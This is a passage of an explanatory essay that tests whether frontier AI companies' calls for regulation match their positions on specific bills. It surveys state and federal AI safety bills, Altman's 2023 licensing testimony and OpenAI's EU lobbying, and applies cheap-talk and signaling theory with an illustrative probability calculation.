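# AI companies' calls for regulation and their positions on specific bills

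## The companies, the bills and the ways of taking a position

Since 2023 the leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have asked governments to regulate them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. Yet when legislators have written bills, the same companies have often opposed them or pressed for changes. For example, in July 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that democratic governments should make the critical decisions about the safety of advanced AI, "not solely" the companies. By early September, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, OpenAI and Google were opposing a Massachusetts proposal that would make developers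 hire outside evaluators, while Anthropic supported it. Whether OpenAI's two positions conflict depends largely on what was in the bill and what the company had asked for.

People in the field call these firms frontier companies because they train models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, led by Altman, makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Dario Amodei is its chief executive, and co-founder Jack Clark has long been a leading voice on its policy work. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later fell out with it, started xAI in 2023. Google does most of its frontier work through Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis runs, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, builds its models under Mark Zuckerberg.

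### How a company takes a position

A bill in an American legislature goes through committee and a vote in one chamber, then through the other chamber, and finally to a governor or president, who can sign or veto it. Legislators can rewrite the text at any point before that last step. A company's position therefore applies to a particular version of the bill, and a company that opposes a bill in April can accept an amended version in August without having changed its mind.

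A company can state its position most exactly in a formal letter to the bill's author, a committee or the governor. In California, committee staff list the organisations for and against a bill in the analysis that legislators read before they vote, and lobbyists use stock phrases to state their positions. Besides "support" and "oppose", a company can be "neutral", which means that it takes no side, often because amendments have met its main objections. "Support if amended" means that the company will support the bill if the legislature makes named changes. "Oppose unless amended" means that the company opposes the bill but will stop opposing it if the legislature makes named changes.

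A company that files "oppose unless amended" and one that files "support if amended" can request the same amendments. If the legislature refuses them all, the first company opposes the bill, while the second only withholds its support. On SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill, Google filed "oppose unless amended" and Anthropic filed "support if amended". Meta registered "concerns", a label that doesn't show how far the company would go in opposing the bill. Illinois uses a less precise method, a witness slip on which a person or organisation marks itself as a proponent, an opponent or without a position.

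Public statements commit a company to less than letters do. Lehane wrote that many provisions of a federal draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026 were "thoughtful and worthy of support", but this does not commit OpenAI to backing the bill in a vote. Testimony is limited in a similar way. Executives answer questions on the record, which makes their words easy to hold against them later, but a hearing may concern a general subject rather than a specific bill, as it did when Altman testified in 2023.

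Companies often take positions in private, through lobbyists who meet legislators and their staff, propose wording and explain what their employer could accept. Federal disclosure reports show how much a company spent and which bills its lobbyists worked on, but companies don't have to disclose which side they took. Lobbyists don't always try to stop a bill. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reported that Illinois lawmakers took up their safety bill, SB 315, while seeking a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists.

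Companies also act through trade associations and political spending. A trade association lobbies for its members, who pay dues and need not sign its letters. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which Google and Meta belong, opposed New York's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act. Outsiders cannot tell from such a letter whether every member agreed with it, and members that did agree had no need to write their own. Political spending is even less tied to the text of a particular bill. A super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, works to elect or defeat legislators who will vote on many bills. Its donors are sometimes company executives acting, at least formally, as private citizens.

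### The kinds of rule, from lightest to heaviest

A leader who calls for "regulation" may mean any of several different things. The lightest is a transparency law, which makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents but does not require permission to release a model. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowing employees. New York's RAISE Act, also a transparency law, imposes largely the same duties with a shorter reporting deadline.

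These laws apply to few companies. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compared them in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) and found that they all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, a threshold that only very expensive projects reach. The heaviest duties fall on developers that also have large revenues. These developers must write a plan that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, how they protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and who inside the company decides on release. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Developers have wide freedom over what goes into the plan, so much of the laws' effect comes from holding them to what they have published.

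Incident reporting rules also require companies to tell the government when something has gone wrong, such as a theft of model weights that leads to injury, or a loss of control over a model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states.

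Independent evaluation is a heavier requirement, because an outside body checks what a developer would otherwise report about itself. The term covers several kinds of check. Illinois requires large developers to retain an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the law, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explained in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Such an auditor could find that a company had followed its plan faithfully even if the plan was poor. The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill of July 2026, would go further for the very largest developers by having a licensed outside organisation assess whether their precautions are adequate, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Massachusetts proposal would require third-party compliance audits and also in-depth safety testing every four months to look for remaining catastrophic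 risks, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026). A company could accept the Illinois audit and object to the Massachusetts testing without contradicting itself, though it should explain where it draws the line and why.

Liability determines who pays after harm has happened. It can cost a company more than a fine, since a court may award damages in proportion to the harm, but a bill can also reduce it, as Illinois SB 3444 would have done. According to the official synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Ordinary carelessness, the usual ground for a lawsuit after an accident, would no longer have been enough to hold a developer liable if it had met the publication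 conditions. A developer could also have met those conditions by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a US federal agency. SB 3444 was thus both a transparency bill and a liability shield, so one could fairly describe a company's support for it as support for regulation or for protection from lawsuits.

Licensing, one of the heaviest options, would require a developer to get government permission before training or releasing a model above some threshold. None of the bills in the table below would do this. The federal proposals use the word in a way that can mislead, since they would license outside evaluators. Zweifel-Keegan noted in *A view from DC* that the June draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release. The FRONTIER Act comes nearest to licensing. It would let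 the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model, or its release, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. But the developer would not have to make its case first, as it would under licensing. It could go ahead until the government stepped in, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

All current US safety rules of this kind come from states, and much of the companies' argument is about whether states or the federal government should write them. Congress can preempt state law, meaning override it, in two ways. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states set stricter rules, as the federal minimum wage does. A federal ceiling forbids states to set rules stricter than the national standard.

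Ceilings vary in breadth. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium, ten years long as first proposed, that would have restricted state laws on nearly every aspect of AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The much narrower June 2026 draft would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how businesses offer and use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum doubted that development and use could be cleanly separated, since a state law about chatbots might require a company to change how it trains or tests the underlying model. The FRONTIER Act's ceiling is limited to certain topics. It would bar states from placing new obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting, which the laws in California, New York and Illinois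 cover.

States can also preempt local rules. The Illinois law stops the state's towns and counties from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 3444 had a different kind of clause, under which the act would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, so Congress would not need to override it.

### The bills and what became of them

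| Bill | Government | Year | Main requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California | 2024 | Safety plans and precautions against catastrophic harm, which the state could enforce in court | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 |
| SB 53 | California | 2025 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Law since September 2025 |
| RAISE Act | New York | 2025 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | Law since December 2025, with later amendments |
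| SB 3444 | Illinois | 2026 | Shield from liability for developers that publish safety protocols | Stalled; returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee, 22 May 2026 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and a yearly independent audit | Law since 6 July 2026 |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal | Massachusetts | 2026 | Safety frameworks, independent audits and outside testing every four months | Senate passed it, 23 July 2026; still pending in early September |
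| Great American AI Act draft | United States | 2026 | Safety frameworks and outside verification, with a three-year limit on state laws | Discussion draft, 4 June 2026; part of it became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | United States | 2026 | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders, with a ceiling on new state duties | Introduced 23 July 2026; in House committee as of September |

The state laws are closely related. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, returned the next year with the narrower SB 53. New York followed, and then Illinois, where SB 315 went from announcement to signature in under eight weeks. Dougherty (2026) reported at the signing that legislators estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market. Lawyers have read the Illinois law in opposite ways. Levi and colleagues counted it as an addition to "an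 emerging patchwork" of state rules, using the companies' word for many differing state laws on one subject. Davis Wright Tremaine saw in it "a common state-level regulatory model". Each description is partly right, because the law's definitions and thresholds closely match those of the earlier laws but its audit requirement is new. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

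The Massachusetts AI provisions are part of an economic development bill that also deals with happy hours, electric scooters and ticket resale. Senators added the provisions on outside audits and testing by amendment during two days of debate. The House had already passed its own version of the wider bill, and State Senator Jo Comerford told constituents that a conference committee, a small group from both chambers, would negotiate the differences. The fate of the AI provisions therefore depended partly on bargaining over unrelated matters.

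U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act in June as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before it is filed as a bill. Seven weeks later they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte's office describes as part of that broader framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action recorded after the day it was introduced.

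## What the charge claims and what would prove it

In August 2024, while California's SB 1047 was waiting for a vote in the state Assembly, Lovely (2024) wrote in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that AI's top industrialists "say they want regulation—until someone tries to regulate them". A month earlier, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) had quoted a typical reply from Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team. He said that sensible proposals for AI regulation existed but that SB 1047 was not one of them. Both could be right, because Ng was judging one bill and Lovely was judging the industry's pattern of behaviour. Testing the charge against a particular company requires splitting it into claims that evidence can confirm or refute.

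### The four premises

For a given company and a given bill, the charge has four premises:

1. The company publicly asked for binding rules of a certain kind.
2. The bill would impose rules of that kind, or milder ones.
3. The company opposed or weakened the bill, either itself or through others.
4. No reason apart from the burden of the bill explains what the company did.

If all four hold, the company's general call for regulation does not show that it would accept binding rules. The bill may still have been a poor one, and the company might accept some other rule. But legislators would have no good reason to use the call to predict how the company will treat their next bill.

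The premise about the company's request fails if the company never asked for binding rules, or wanted them only at a later stage. According to Goldman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said on a podcast in June 2024 that SB 1047 came too early. He wanted the industry to agree first on responsible scaling policies, which are companies' own published commitments about how they will handle more capable models. Someone who had always held that view could decline to support the bill without contradicting themselves. If a leader asks only for "guardrails", the request is too vague for anyone to show that a particular bill matches it.

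A company's request is hard to compare with a bill because rules differ in more than strictness. The version of SB 1047 that Goldman described required developers to undergo yearly audits and certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. A company that had asked for licensing could hardly complain that the audits were too intrusive, but it could fairly say that it had never asked for its staff to risk perjury charges. The level of government also matters. If a company asked specifically for a federal agency, a state bill is not quite what it requested. If it asked for regulation without saying from whom, its preference for Congress is a reason for opposing the bill and belongs under the fourth premise.

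The third premise fails if the company's amendments made the bill clearer or stronger, or if the company did nothing more than belong to a trade association that opposed the bill. Lovely reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, which opposed SB 1047. The companies' own positions on the bill differed. People can also disagree about whether an amendment "weakened" a bill, since a narrower bill is sometimes easier to enforce and more likely to pass.

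The premise about motive is the hardest to establish. Companies rarely publish their private reasons, and one that dislikes the cost of a bill can usually find a more respectable objection. But a company that sincerely wants regulation may also oppose a duty because it is expensive and does little for safety, just as a doctor who favours medical regulation may oppose a useless form. If the company would still have objected had the duty cost it nothing, the burden is not the whole explanation.

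### Hypocrisy, changes of mind, divided companies and bargaining

The charge does not depend on what anyone believes, so proving it does not require proving hypocrisy. An executive can ask for regulation in good faith, then find the duties less attractive once a bill sets them out and complying would cost money. Nobody has lied in that case, but the original request was still a poor guide to the company's behaviour.

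Companies can also change their minds. If a company asked for licensing in 2023 and later explained why it now thought licensing was a mistake, the charge would not apply to it for opposing a licensing bill introduced after that explanation. But if it announces its new view only when a bill is about to pass, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has changed its mind or is just reluctant to accept the rule.

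Sometimes different parts of a company want different things. *Walking the CSR Talk in Politics*, by He, Henisz and colleagues, notes that the managers who write about a firm's values often work separately from those who lobby. A researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely that safety colleagues seemed broadly to support SB 1047 and were annoyed by Anthropic's letter asking for amendments. Internal disagreement may explain why a company's statements and its lobbying diverge, but it doesn't make the statements reliable evidence, because legislators will hear the lobbyists' position.

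During negotiations, a company bargaining over a bill can look much like one trying to block it. A company that files "oppose unless amended" may mean exactly what it says, in which case it should specify the amendments it wants and stop opposing the bill once legislators adopt them.

### Regulatory capture

The charge conflicts with a prediction of the theory of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated companies. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms support strict rules such as licensing because these keep out new competitors. On that theory, a company that calls for licensing really wants it. This was a common suspicion about Altman's request to Congress in May 2023, as Goldman recalled. A critic cannot hold both that OpenAI wanted licensing to shut out rivals and that it never wanted licensing. Both accusations can be true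 only if they concern different rules, with a company seeking rules that hurt its rivals more and resisting rules that hurt itself more.

Scholars now use the term more broadly. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition includes lobbying that leaves rules too weak. In January and February 2024, the researchers interviewed 17 AI policy experts from government, research and civil society. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees worried about weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of these thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run already cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees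 did not believe industry had captured US AI policy at that point.

The interviews give little support to the idea that AI companies called for regulation mainly to shut out rivals, although the sample was small and the interviews took place before any state had passed a frontier safety law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly observes that large technology firms have often turned existing regulation to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers. The risk of capture remains, partly because legislators who know they don't understand a technology ask the people who do, and in AI many of those people work for the companies concerned. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats this problem as typical of fast-moving and concentrated industries.

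### Three hypothetical companies

Suppose a company has asked for licensing for years, and a legislature writes a licensing bill. The bill creates an agency but sets no deadline for its decisions, so an application could wait indefinitely. The company opposes the bill. The first three premises hold, because the company asked for this kind of rule and then resisted it, but the missing deadline gives it a reason to object that is unrelated to disliking licences. The charge would regain its force if legislators added a deadline and the company still opposed the bill.

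A company might back only bills that cannot pass. In a similar case in 2021, Greenpeace activists posing as headhunters recorded Keith McCoy, a senior lobbyist for the oil company Exxon Mobil, calling a carbon tax "a nonstarter" and saying that supporting one gave Exxon a talking point (Volcovici, 2021, *Exxon Lobbyist Duped by Greenpeace Says Climate Policy was a Ploy*). Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, apologised and said the remarks did not reflect the company's positions (Axios, 2021, *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace*). A company that followed McCoy's reasoning would not have opposed the bills it backed, so the third premise would fail, but its support would reveal almost nothing about whether it would accept the tax. The four premises are therefore only one way to discredit a call for regulation, and a company's support for a bill deserves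 less weight when the bill had little chance of passing.

A third company stays silent while a bill is moving and endorses it after the governor has signed. Silence is not opposition, so the charge may not apply. The endorsement is still weak evidence of support, because it came too late to affect whether the company would have to comply. Later actions could strengthen that evidence, such as supporting a similar bill in another state or defending the law against repeal.

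### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have studied when one party should believe another that has reasons to mislead it. They call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) describes such talk as "unmediated, non-binding, and payoff-irrelevant", meaning that the words pass directly between the parties, commit nobody and do not by themselves change what anyone gains.

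Cheap talk can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not, and a receiver whose action affects them both. The sender does best by dividing the possible facts into ranges and revealing only which range the truth falls in. The closer the two parties' preferences are, the more informative the messages can be. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that the sender can reveal everything if their interests coincide, but that the messages carry no information if their interests are directly opposed.

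A company's call for regulation fits this model fairly well. The company knows how strict a rule it would accept, and legislators don't. When it says "We support regulation", they learn that the strictest rule it would accept lies somewhere between a reporting duty and a licence, which is a very wide range. They learn more when the company wants roughly the same rule as they do.

Two papers give reasons not to dismiss such calls altogether. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports laboratory tests of the model in which people passed on less information as their interests diverged, but still more than the theory predicted. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, at one end of a continuum and statements that cannot be false at the other. Much real communication falls somewhere in between. An executive's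 words to Congress do, because opponents can quote them for years.

A costly signal is more convincing only if it costs more for those who lack the quality it is meant to show. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed this with employers who cannot tell how productive an applicant is. One group of workers is worth 1 to employers and the other is worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. Employers decide to pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else.

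A less productive worker will skip education if the wage of 1 exceeds the higher wage minus the cost of education, so 1 > 2 − *y\**, or *y\** > 1. A more productive worker will get the education if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, or *y\** < 2. At any threshold between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, so employers can tell the two groups apart, even though education in this example makes no one more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

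Supporting a specific bill that might pass can work in the same way. A company willing to accept the rule gives up little by supporting it, while one that hopes to avoid the rule gives up a lot. Spending heavily on a campaign for "responsible AI" would not distinguish the two, since both could afford it equally. Endorsing a rule that places little burden on the company would not distinguish them either. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors must do it too. A company with that motive would endorse the bill even if it was unwilling to accept a rule that changed its conduct.

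Spence set aside reputation, which helps the companies' defenders. People look for jobs only occasionally, but someone who returns to the same market repeatedly may benefit from building a reputation for accurate signals. Frontier companies deal with the same legislators year after year, and a company that broke its word on one bill would find it harder to get them to listen on the next.

### An illustrative calculation

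Invented numbers can illustrate how much more an observer learns from a company's position on a bill than from its general call for regulation. Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the company is sincere, meaning that it wants binding rules and would accept them. Suppose also that 95% of sincere companies make general calls for regulation, and that 90% of insincere ones do too because such calls are popular and have little downside.

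The observer updates by multiplying the odds by the ratio of the two percentages. Even odds times 95/90 gives about 1.06 to 1, or a 51% chance of sincerity. The observer learns almost nothing about sincerity from the call, even if every word of it is true.

Now suppose that sincere companies oppose a given bill 30% of the time, since some bills really are bad, and that insincere ones oppose it 90% of the time. If the odds that a company is sincere again start out even, its opposition to one bill multiplies them by 30/90, which gives 1 to 3, or a 25% probability. Opposition to a second bill, if independent, gives 1 to 9, or 10%. (Counting the general call as well raises these figures only slightly, to 26% and 10.5%.) Not opposing a bill is also evidence under these assumptions, because sincere companies refrain 70% of the time and insincere ones 10%. If a company opposed two bills but not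 a third, the probability that it is sincere would rise from 10% to about 44%.

The second opposition has this effect only if it is independent of the first, and often it won't be. A company that opposes a California bill because it believes only Congress should regulate frontier AI will oppose a New York bill for the same reason, so the second opposition is predictable from the first. Bills that copy each other's wording create the same problem, because one disputed clause can produce several objections. Suppose that, after one opposition, a sincere company would oppose the next bill 80% of the time and an insincere one 95%. The second opposition then lowers the chance of sincerity from 25% to about 22%, rather than to 10%. Opposition to five state bills may therefore be little more evidence than opposition to one.

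The result also depends heavily on the 30%, the share of sincere companies that would oppose the bill. If a bill is so badly drafted that 80% of them would oppose it, a company's opposition lowers the chance that it is sincere only from 50% to 47%. Much of the argument about particular bills is about this share, because a defender who says a bill was unworkable is claiming that the share was high for that bill.

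### How often companies lobby against their own statements

Even odds are a convenient starting point, but research on other industries gives some idea of how far companies' statements usually match their lobbying. Most lobbying records don't show which side a company took, so He and colleagues used records from five states that require organisations to declare their position on each bill: Colorado, Iowa, Nebraska, New Jersey and Wisconsin. They collected 388,083 declarations on 33,890 bills from 2015 to 2020 and matched them with a list of 5,538 listed firms. They used software to identify bills on environmental and social issues, and inferred from the political leaning of each bill's sponsors whether it would help or hinder the cause. They then compared the firms' positions with how much the firms wrote about those causes in their annual reports.

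In the study, firms that wrote more about environmental or social causes were no more supportive of them in their lobbying. On social issues, there was weak evidence that they were less supportive. Writing and lobbying matched better at firms whose policies required the board to oversee political activity. The study shows that a firm's general enthusiasm is a poor guide to its positions, as one would expect if firms can voice support without having to act on it. It does not show that the firms broke specific promises, because writing about the environment is not the same as asking for a particular law. The sponsors' politics are also a rough guide to what a bill would do.

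Climate policy is closer to the AI case, since many companies have made definite pledges. *58% of Top Companies’ Climate Commitments Clash with Their Own Corporate Lobbying* (2023), by the think tank InfluenceMap, covered 293 of the world's largest companies and rated 21.5% of them at "significant risk" of greenwashing and 36.5% at "moderate risk". Euronews (2023) instead reported the total as nearly 60% of the companies that had net-zero or similar targets. About 93% of the companies mentioned such targets on their websites, but InfluenceMap found only a very weak correlation between talking about net zero and supporting climate policy. Its ratings include lobbying by each company's trade associations, so they don't isolate the company's own actions. They also don't show whether a company had a good reason to oppose a particular measure.

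A company's business predicts its lobbying better than its statements do. US-listed firms spend an average of $267,000 a year on lobbying against climate policy and $195,000 on lobbying for it, according to *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2026). Firms that lobby against it are more carbon-intensive, and firms that lobby for it produce more green innovation. *Climate exposure drives firm political behavior* (2026), which combines 20 years of earnings calls with lobbying data on more than 11,000 firms, argues that firms that stand to gain new markets push for ambitious policy, while firms that face costly rules try to shape or slow them. For the fourth premise, this means a company's stated reason is most believable when it leads the company to take a position against its commercial interest.

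These patterns can change. The share of European companies whose lobbying at least partly matched the Paris climate goals rose from one in four in 2019 to about half in 2025, according to e-mc2.gr's *European firms ramping up lobbying for climate action, report finds*. In a study of more than 8,500 listed companies reported by Trellis (2025), around three-quarters disclosed nothing about their climate lobbying.

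There is less evidence on AI companies. Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support AI regulation in public are "often much less supportive in private", but they cite outside reports for this, not their own interviews. Their 17 interviews with experts concern how companies exert influence. Experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13.

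In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for 27 such mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. One mechanism, "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety or ethics without meaningful action, is close to the charge. But 25 of the articles came from the researchers' own collection, and the two people who read each article chose exactly the same labels for only 21 of the 100 before discussing their differences. The study describes how news reports portray influence, and the researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Its results therefore cannot replace the invented percentages in the calculation above.

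### Specific, curable and followed by support

Nobody can observe a company's motives directly, so the best available evidence on the fourth premise is what happens to the company's objection when legislators respond to it. Three tests help in assessing that evidence.

A specific objection identifies a provision and explains what is wrong with it. For example, in its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic objected to "broad pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state act against a developer before any catastrophe had happened, and proposed an alternative. The claim that regulation stifles innovation is not specific, because it can be made about any bill. Birhane and colleagues found that it was the most common argument in the articles they studied.

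An objection is curable if legislators could meet it and still have a binding rule. OpenAI told Wiener, SB 1047's author, that the federal government should regulate serious AI risks because they were matters of national security, according to a New York Times report that Lovely cites. No amendment to the state bill could have met that objection. It may have been sincere, but the way to test it is to see whether OpenAI supports a federal bill that would bind it. Some objections are curable only in name, because meeting them would remove every duty that the company doesn't already perform.

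The last test is whether a company supported a bill after legislators fixed what it had objected to. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argued that SB 1047's emergency shutdown requirement would effectively kill open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). Wiener amended the bill to make clear that the requirement did not cover such models. In mid-August 2024, Lovely still described the firm as leading the most intense opposition to the bill. This shows that resolving the objection was not enough to win the firm's support, but it does not prove that the objection was a pretext, because the firm had others.

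Results will often be less clear than that. Legislators may resolve only part of an objection, or create a new problem while fixing an old one, and a company can then reasonably move to neutrality rather than support. A company that raises a new objection each time legislators address the last one is harder to defend. Support also has to come while the bill can still fail, because after that the company gives up little by praising a law it must obey anyway.

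## Altman's 2023 licensing proposal and OpenAI's record since

The charge is easiest to test on a company that has made a specific proposal, as OpenAI did. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who was worried about the technology. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023).

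### What Altman asked for

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three rules in plain English. In the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman's answer has three parts:

1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
2. The government would set safety standards, including specific tests that a model must pass before release. One might check whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
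3. Independent experts, from outside both the company and the agency, would audit whether a model met those standards.

Altman's request was strong. Senator Lindsey Graham suggested that companies would behave better if an agency could put them out of business by withdrawing their licence, and Altman agreed that it should have that power. He went further than Montgomery, the witness from the other company at the hearing, who doubted that the country needed a new agency at all. Hendrix recorded that when Senator Peter Welch compared a licence for an AI system to one for a nuclear reactor, Altman called it a great analogy. Altman also supported lighter duties, such as publishing a model's test results on release.

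Altman wanted the licence to apply only to the most capable models. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but that he would prefer one based on particular abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating people's beliefs. Models below the threshold would face a different set of rules. He did not want to burden start-ups, open-source developers or independent researchers with duties that OpenAI could handle and they could not, though he said that they should still have to "comply with things". This makes it harder to argue that he wanted licensing to crush small rivals, but a new company that hoped to train a frontier model would still have needed a licence.

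When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what kind of licensing scheme he had in mind, Altman said it was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people), not for "what these models are capable of today". He said that reaching that point might take a long time. Asked about the six-month pause in training that Elon Musk and others had recently called for, he said that audits, safety standards and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) mattered more than pausing for a set period.

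His written testimony was more cautious. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a capability threshold, along with incentives to comply. Registration can be much lighter than licensing, because a developer may only have to tell the government about its model. But in *Questions for the Record*, his replies to senators' follow-up questions, Altman (2023) again supported licensing for future models more capable than those that had already proved safe. He sent these replies on 22 June, five weeks after the hearing. He compared licensing AI with the licences that governments require in air travel, banking and drug manufacturing, and suggested that licensees might have to assess risks before release and adopt the best available security.

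### What he left open

Altman did not endorse a particular bill. He did not say how quickly the agency would have to decide on a licence application or how a developer could appeal. In June he acknowledged that it was still an open question how to define the models that would need a licence.

Altman also did not say whether he preferred federal or state law. He came closest after Marcus warned that companies would struggle if every country had its own rules, or if Missouri's rules differed from California's. Altman said he wanted to "echo support" for what Marcus had said, but then talked about international standards. In his June answers, he backed efforts to "harmonize" what governments expect of AI developers. He cited a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US–EU council and other global initiatives. He did not ask Congress to override state law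 on either occasion.

Altman probably wanted a federal agency, since he was addressing the US Senate and his written testimony referred to "the U.S. government". But calling for a federal agency does not imply that states should stay out. American banks, one of his own comparisons, answer to both federal and state regulators.

Altman told Graham that companies should bear clear responsibility for harm, and that OpenAI was not claiming the immunity that US law gives internet platforms for what their users post. In June he added that businesses that build on AI services, and people who use those services, should share the responsibility.

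Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, closed it by describing industries that tell Congress they favour rules, "but not those rules", and turn out to dislike every rule. He said he sensed that the witnesses' willingness to accept rules was "genuine and authentic".

### Lobbying on the EU AI Act

Five weeks later, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, described OpenAI's dealings with European officials, using documents that TIME magazine had obtained through freedom of information requests. The officials were working on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, which puts strict duties such as traceability and human oversight on systems it classes as "high risk". Most of the lobbying in the documents took place in 2022, before Altman testified, so they are weak evidence that he was asking for regulation in Washington while his staff fought it in Brussels.

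In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told the European Commission they were worried that the EU's proposed AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. OpenAI followed up in September with a seven-page white paper, in which it argued that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work, and suggested relying on the Act's labelling rules instead. The company also wanted to be able to make quick safety updates to its systems without first going through a long official assessment, and it sought exceptions for some uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check.

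OpenAI got much of this. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and put powerful general-purpose models in a separate category with fewer duties, a change OpenAI told TIME it had supported. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that the company asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its comments and that the Act had changed substantially since.

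The documents show that OpenAI tried to make a binding rule lighter, which establishes the third premise of the charge but not the first. OpenAI sent its white paper eight months before Altman asked for licensing, and when he did ask, he said that current models did not need it. A company that wanted strict rules for future systems and light ones for its existing products could have done everything the documents describe. But outsiders can't easily tell such a company from one that always wants the strict rules to start a little later.

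Altman had many criticisms of the EU's AI Act. Soon after the hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He later withdrew the warning and said the company had no plans to leave.

### The letter against SB 1047

OpenAI (2024) sent State Senator Scott Wiener a letter about California's SB 1047 on 21 August 2024, near the end of the bill's passage through the legislature. The company marked its position as "OPPOSE" rather than "oppose unless amended".

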